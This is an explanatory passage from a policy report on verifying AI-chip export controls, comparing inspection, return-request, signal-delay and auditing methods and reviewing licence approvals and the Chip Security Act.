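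The customers that suppliers dropped without being required to are closer to a cost of due diligence. Crosignani and colleagues suggest that suppliers feared these customers would resell goods to listed companies or be listed themselves. The study does not separate the two motives, and only the first is about checking what happens after a sale. The increase of 50% to 75% is also small in absolute terms. Affected suppliers dropped about one unlisted Chinese customer every two years on average, so the increase means less than one extra customer dropped per supplier each year.

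The sample covers many industries and mostly predates the AI chip controls. Nvidia, which has had more buyers than chips in recent years, may have different losses from a telecoms parts maker that depended on Huawei.

### Who benefits from heavier or lighter duties?

Strict duties favour large firms because many compliance costs do not depend on sales. A programme with three employees and a few databases might cost $500,000 a year. That is 2.5% of revenue for a reseller with $20 million in sales, but 0.0025% for a server maker with $20 billion. If small resellers leave the market, universities and start-ups will have fewer suppliers, although governments will also have fewer companies to monitor.

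The section 5949 estimate has the same problem. Small firms would pay $352 million of the first-year cost, or 72%. That is roughly their share of the companies registered to sell to the government, so small and large firms would pay similar amounts on average even though their revenues differ. The FAR Council says it found no alternative that would reduce the burden on small firms and still achieve the law's aims.

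Foreign rivals can also gain. Companies told GAO that some foreign manufacturers were replacing American parts to avoid US rules. Crosignani and colleagues found that non-American suppliers of listed Chinese companies had higher revenue after the listings, especially those in US-allied countries. In its economic model *Decoupling Risks* (2025), the think tank ITIF warns that American chipmakers would earn less if they lost access to the Chinese commercial market, which could reduce their research spending.

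These are mainly arguments against restricting sales, not against checking who the buyer is. ITIF models a broad separation of the two markets, which is much more drastic than asking a Malaysian reseller for its customer's address. A foreign rival gains from due diligence only if it can skip the same checks. A Taiwanese server maker that uses Nvidia's chips is also subject to the EAR, so moving the order there would not avoid the checks. The maker of a Chinese accelerator built without US technology could benefit.

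Light due-diligence duties also have costs, but these do not appear in the seller's accounts. If a server maker saves $2,000 by skipping an inquiry and the servers reach a Chinese military laboratory, the company keeps both the saving and the profit. The public bears the security risk and pays for the investigation. According to Torres Trade Law, the White House has asked Congress to raise BIS's enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million.

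In principle, a government should require another check when it prevents more harm than it costs everyone, including the honest customers it delays, but that harm is very hard to price. Crosignani and colleagues say there is no systematic evidence on how the economic losses from export controls compare with the security gains. The costs are easier to estimate, and they make a much clearer case for intensive checks on large orders through unfamiliar resellers than on every sale.

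Leaving the decision to each company also means that careful sellers lose business to careless ones. For example, some of the buyers that Analog Devices blocked could have gone to a competitor that asked fewer questions. A duty that applies to every seller reduces that disadvantage, at least among companies subject to US law.

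## Which checks can stand in for tracing every tier?

Even a careful seller depends on what its buyer says about the next buyer. An inspector can avoid this by checking where the chips are now. If 1,000 accelerators sold for use in Malaysia are running in Malaysia, the number of traders who handled them matters much less.

Export controls do not supply such a check themselves. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that the US chip rules assume someone can confirm the user and detect diversion after a sale, but provide no means of doing either. Avellar and Grunewald compare ten methods that could start within about a year. Six of them concern location:

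| Method | What the checker does | Effectiveness | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document tracing | Follows a sample of chips through invoices, shipping papers and warehouse records | Low | Not invasive |
| Site inspection | Visits the data centre and compares serial numbers with records | High | Invasive |
| Fixed cameras | Watches the servers remotely | Medium | Relatively invasive, during setup |
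| Guided video tour | Directs an employee with a camera around the site | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Return request | Asks the owner to send in particular chips at short notice | High | Relatively invasive |
| Signal delay | Times a chip's replies to a server in a known place | High | Not invasive |

A method rated "high" would be hard to evade even for a buyer backed by a government. A sophisticated buyer could get around a "medium" method, and one with moderate resources could defeat a "low" one. These ratings are the two researchers' judgements, not test results. Return requests and signal delay are both new to export control, so their high ratings are forecasts.

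### Papers, visits and cameras

An auditor traces documents by picking chips at random and following each one from the maker to the data centre. The auditor first compares the licence with the invoice, purchase order and export declaration, then checks the carrier's tracking data and the warehouse's records to see whether the goods moved as declared. Sampling keeps the cost down, but the auditor may be unable to trace a chip past a foreign reseller that refuses to share its records, and documents are easy to forge. Avellar and Grunewald would use this method mainly to confirm that American companies and their subsidiaries are not selling directly to forbidden buyers.

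Site inspections produce better evidence, but a buyer can stage one, as the replica servers in the Super Micro case show. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's law firm. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors get the names of company representatives in advance, examine labels for tampering and make sure the machines work. Serial-number stickers are easy to copy, but a working advanced AI chip can prove its identity with an internal secret key that is much harder to imitate.

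Video costs less than travel but gives a dishonest owner more chances to cheat, for example by replacing the live picture with an AI-generated one. With fixed cameras, an auditor can place each camera in view of another, so that anyone who tampers with one appears on the other. On a guided tour, the auditor can ask the employee to open a particular rack or hold up a code the auditor has just supplied.

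An inspector who visits only the data centres on a customer's list could miss smuggled chips, because a smuggler will not list a warehouse holding servers bound for China. The International Atomic Energy Agency had a similar problem in Iraq in the late 1980s, when it relied heavily on inspecting declared sites and failed to detect the country's secret nuclear weapons programme.

### Asking for a chip back

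Under a return request, BIS would choose serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or trade office. The deadline would make it hard to bring a chip back from another country in time. Staff would check the chips and return them. A late or missing chip would lead to an investigation.

Avellar and Grunewald expect that sending in chips would cause little disruption, because data centres already replace faulty ones. They cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100s and H100s in which operators replaced about 0.45% a year. BIS could also lend the owner a spare. The process may be more awkward with the newest systems, such as Blackwell racks, where a technician might have to remove a liquid-cooled tray of four GPUs to send in one.

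Embassies would need secure storage and staff who can recognise a replica or a chip with a swapped serial number. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few high-risk places, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

### How many chips does an inspector need to check?

An inspector does not have to find every chip to discover that many are missing. If chips are chosen at random from a large fleet, the chance that the sample includes at least one missing chip is:

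Chance of detection = 1 − (1 − share missing)ⁿ

Here n is the number of chips sampled. If 5% of the chips are missing, each pick has a 95% chance of landing on a chip that is still there. The chance that all 60 picks do so is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%, so the inspector has about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip.

| Share of chips missing | Chance that a sample of 60 finds one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
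|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.8% | 29 |
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 1% | 45% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 6% | 2,995 |

Fleet size hardly affects how well sampling works. A sample of 60 chips is about as effective for an owner with 100,000 chips as for one with 10,000, so sampling costs the biggest buyers the least relative to the value at stake. It is poor at catching an owner who sells only a few chips out of thousands.

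Replicas make the sample less useful. If 5% of the chips are missing and the inspector mistakes half of the replicas left in their place for real chips, the chance of detection falls from 95% to 78%.

All of this requires a list of serial numbers from the companies that made and sold the hardware. An owner who writes the list can leave out the chips that went to China, and without a list, an inspector can only pick from the chips still in the racks.

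BIS does not have a list of the chips each site holds today. Its licence and export records give quantities and users for past shipments, and its general record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs. It does require these logs from data centres in one special programme, which also report twice a year. Avellar and Grunewald propose a central register of chips and their owners, but resellers abroad would have to report each resale, and some governments may not cooperate.

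The register would also have to record repairs. If 0.45% of chips are replaced each year, a sample of 60 chips from a year-old list has about a 24% chance of including at least one that an honest owner has replaced. The owner would need proof that the old chip went back to the manufacturer or a recycler.

### What signal delay can prove

Measuring signal delay is one way to check every connected chip. A landmark, which is a server in a known place, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back, and the landmark measures how long the exchange took.

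The time limits how far away the chip can be, because a signal travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. It has to go there and back, so:

Greatest possible distance in kilometres = 200 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

Suppose a landmark in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in 5 milliseconds. The chip is then at most 500 kilometres away, or 750 if the signal travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum. The nearest part of China is well over 1,500 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip is not in China.

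A slow reply proves much less, because a reply after 40 milliseconds could come from a chip 4,000 kilometres away or from one in Malaysia on a congested network. The method is also weaker near a border. Hanoi is less than 150 kilometres from China, so a landmark there would need a reply within little more than a millisecond to rule China out.

Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the landmarks. The upper annual figure is about the price of 420 accelerators at $30,000 each. A basic prototype already exists for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own version, which will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips.

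The method's main weakness is that it would not detect diversion during shipping or storage, because a chip cannot reply until it is installed. A register with a reporting deadline for each chip could help. But a missed deadline would not prove diversion, because an honest buyer may be waiting months for a power connection.

A determined operator might also manipulate signal timing or gain control of a landmark. More landmarks and a registered site for each chip would make this harder. Ansari argues that hardware checks in general should aim to reveal tampering, because making them tamper-proof is unrealistic.

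A chip's location also doesn't show whether a Chinese company is renting it. To detect such rentals, Avellar and Grunewald propose auditing cloud companies' billing and allocation records, a check they rate "medium". Their audits would add up the computing work each customer does over time. But the remote-access rule BIS issued in November limits the capacity a customer can use, so an auditor would also need to know how many chips the customer had at once.

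### Who would do the checking?

BIS has the legal power to inspect but lacks enough staff and adequate systems. CSIS's *Improved Export Controls Enforcement Technology Needed for U.S. National Security*, written soon after the first chip controls, described analysts relying mainly on Google searches and Excel because the main government databases had limited functions and kept crashing. It recommended another $44.6 million a year, including funding for 48 more enforcement posts.

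The government has requested $450 million for BIS in fiscal 2027. Avellar and Grunewald do not think that would fully close the gap, even if Congress provides it. The reason is limited staff time. If each visit took three working days, including travel and paperwork, the single officer who covered South-East Asia and Australasia in 2025 could have visited only about 80 sites a year.

Exporters know more about their own products than BIS does, and a server maker can compare serial numbers with its sales records without asking the agency for anything. But an exporter that finds missing chips may lose a customer and face a penalty, so it has reasons not to look very hard.

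Private auditors are the third option. Onni Aarne and Erich Grunewald argued for them in a March 2026 paper, *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*. BIS would accredit the auditors, who could inspect sites or check whether an exporter had asked its customers the right questions. No such system exists yet, but one could expand faster than a government agency.

If the audited company chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor has a reason to please it. In the Super Micro case, one defendant allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor. BIS could reduce this problem by assigning auditors itself, setting their fees and repeating some of their inspections. Suppose an auditor earns $2 million a year and would lose its accreditation if BIS caught a false report. If BIS repeated 5% of inspections, each false report would carry an expected loss of $100,000. That is enough to discourage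 an auditor from filing a false report for a $20,000 fee, but a smuggler with a $100 million order could easily offer more.

### The licence as a check on the buyer

A licence application lets the government examine a buyer before the chips leave. On 15 January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some chips going from the United States to China. To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualifies, but a Blackwell GPU does not because its total processing performance is about 40,000.

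Among other things, the applicant has to certify that:

- the sale will not delay orders from American customers
- the total computing power of that model sent to China will be no more than half of what American customers have received
- the chips are not for military use
- the recipient screens remote users, and the applicant has listed those in China and seven other countries
- an independent American laboratory will test a sample from every shipment before export

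The laboratory must not own a stake in any party to the sale or benefit from the export beyond its fee, and BIS can disqualify it at any time. But the laboratory tests only whether the chips perform as described. The exporter and the buyer supply most of the information about the buyer, although BIS says it will routinely confirm parts of it.

One approved buyer shows how weak that part of the review can be. *ABD, Nvidia çipleri için onay verdi* (Swanson, Huang and Bradsher, 2026), a New York Times investigation published in Turkish translation, reports that the US government cleared a Chinese company called New Matrix to build H200s into AI computers. The company was 17 months old. Its registered address, in an industrial park on the edge of Beijing, was an empty shell with wires hanging in place of lights, and the building's directory did not list it.

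Chinese company records linked New Matrix's owners to Wise Road Capital, an investment fund the Commerce Department put on its trade blacklist in 2024, according to Mills (2026) in *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling*. Two analysts thought New Matrix might be a front for companies connected to the fund, but 彭 (2026), in *爭議＋1！紐時查訪組裝輝達H200中企美國廠發現竟是「空殼」*, stresses that this is their inference, not an official finding. Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* reports that a second approved company also had an empty office.

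One visit or phone call to New Matrix's property manager would have raised the question of diversion before BIS approved the sale. New Matrix also had little online presence, and BIS's own red flags include a buyer with almost none. An empty office does not prove diversion, because a young company may register one address and work at another, or may not have started work yet.

Political pressure may have made the review less careful. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who say Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster.

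BIS approved 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, about a quarter of the 3.4 million requested, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) gives the period as December 2025 to May 2026. Nobody has established how many of these chips reached China. Reviewers did not approve everything requested, but they can refuse a hidden buyer only after discovering who it is.

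### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

The Chip Security Act would require some form of checking after the sale. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). A version filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would give the Commerce Secretary up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered products that companies export, reexport or transfer abroad. The mechanism must make it possible to verify whether someone has illegally diverted the product.

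The draft law lists inspections and company statements as alternatives to tracking chips by signal, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). If the Commerce Department accepted statements alone, the law could add little to the certificates that smugglers already sign.

The wording on inspections is also weak. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, points out that the March text calls for "periodic" audits but does not require them to be random or at short notice. The replica servers in the Super Micro case support the objection, but the Commerce Department could fix this in its own rules.

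The bill gained support quickly in December. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), citing Politico, reports that the Senate Banking Committee chairman had backed a group of chip bills for the first time. Negotiators then put the Chip Security Act in the same annual defence bill as the MATCH Act. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that Congress was on track to pass the controls within days. The House Rules Committee had to consider the defence bill first, according to Techkoll.

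The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the tracking requirements in March as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. Its own product suggests that Foster is right about the basic technology, but the fact that it works for willing customers does not show that it would work against owners who want to cheat.

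Mills, citing Bloomberg, reports that Nvidia has begun to require companies seeking cloud partner status, particularly in South-East Asia, to enrol in software that tracks where their chips are. Enrolment does not automatically share the location with Nvidia or the US government, so if a partner keeps the data to itself, nobody else can use it to detect diversion. The requirement also does not apply to buyers that do not want partner status, such as a small reseller.

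Data-centre owners reasonably object that a record of how many chips each company has, and where, would reveal its expansion plans if it were stolen or leaked. A delay check could limit this risk by reporting only that a chip is outside forbidden countries, while return requests and site visits reveal more.

Hackers could also attack any new remote function in a chip. Checking location does not require the ability to read a customer's data or switch the chip off, and Avellar and Grunewald recommend limiting the location software's access to the rest of the chip. Buyers would still have to trust Nvidia's word about these limits unless outside experts could examine the code.

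That distrust could reduce sales. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, and other governments might also hesitate to buy American chips that report their location. The risk to sales is smaller where buyers have no comparable alternative, but it will grow if Chinese accelerators improve. A government can reduce this risk by offering something in return, such as faster licences for data centres that share their location data.

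### Parts that cannot report their location

These methods are of little use for the pumps and valves in chipmaking tools. A vacuum valve has no secret key or network connection, so a landmark server cannot time its reply. Many small parts carry only a model number or batch code, so an inspector cannot list individual items to sample.

A return request would be even less practical. A technician has to stop an etcher and open its vacuum system to remove a valve. Valves and seals also wear out, so a plant that cannot return one may have thrown it away. An order of 50 valves at $400 each is worth $20,000, which might not cover the cost of one inspection.

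High-bandwidth memory is valuable enough to justify more effort, but a loose stack cannot connect to a network. The best time to check it is before a packager joins it to a processor, when a government can question the few companies that make and package it. BIS takes a similar approach when it vets chip designers through foundries.

For ordinary valves, an auditor can still compare a distributor's purchases with its sales and ask where the difference went. This is document tracing, the only location method that Avellar and Grunewald rate "low".
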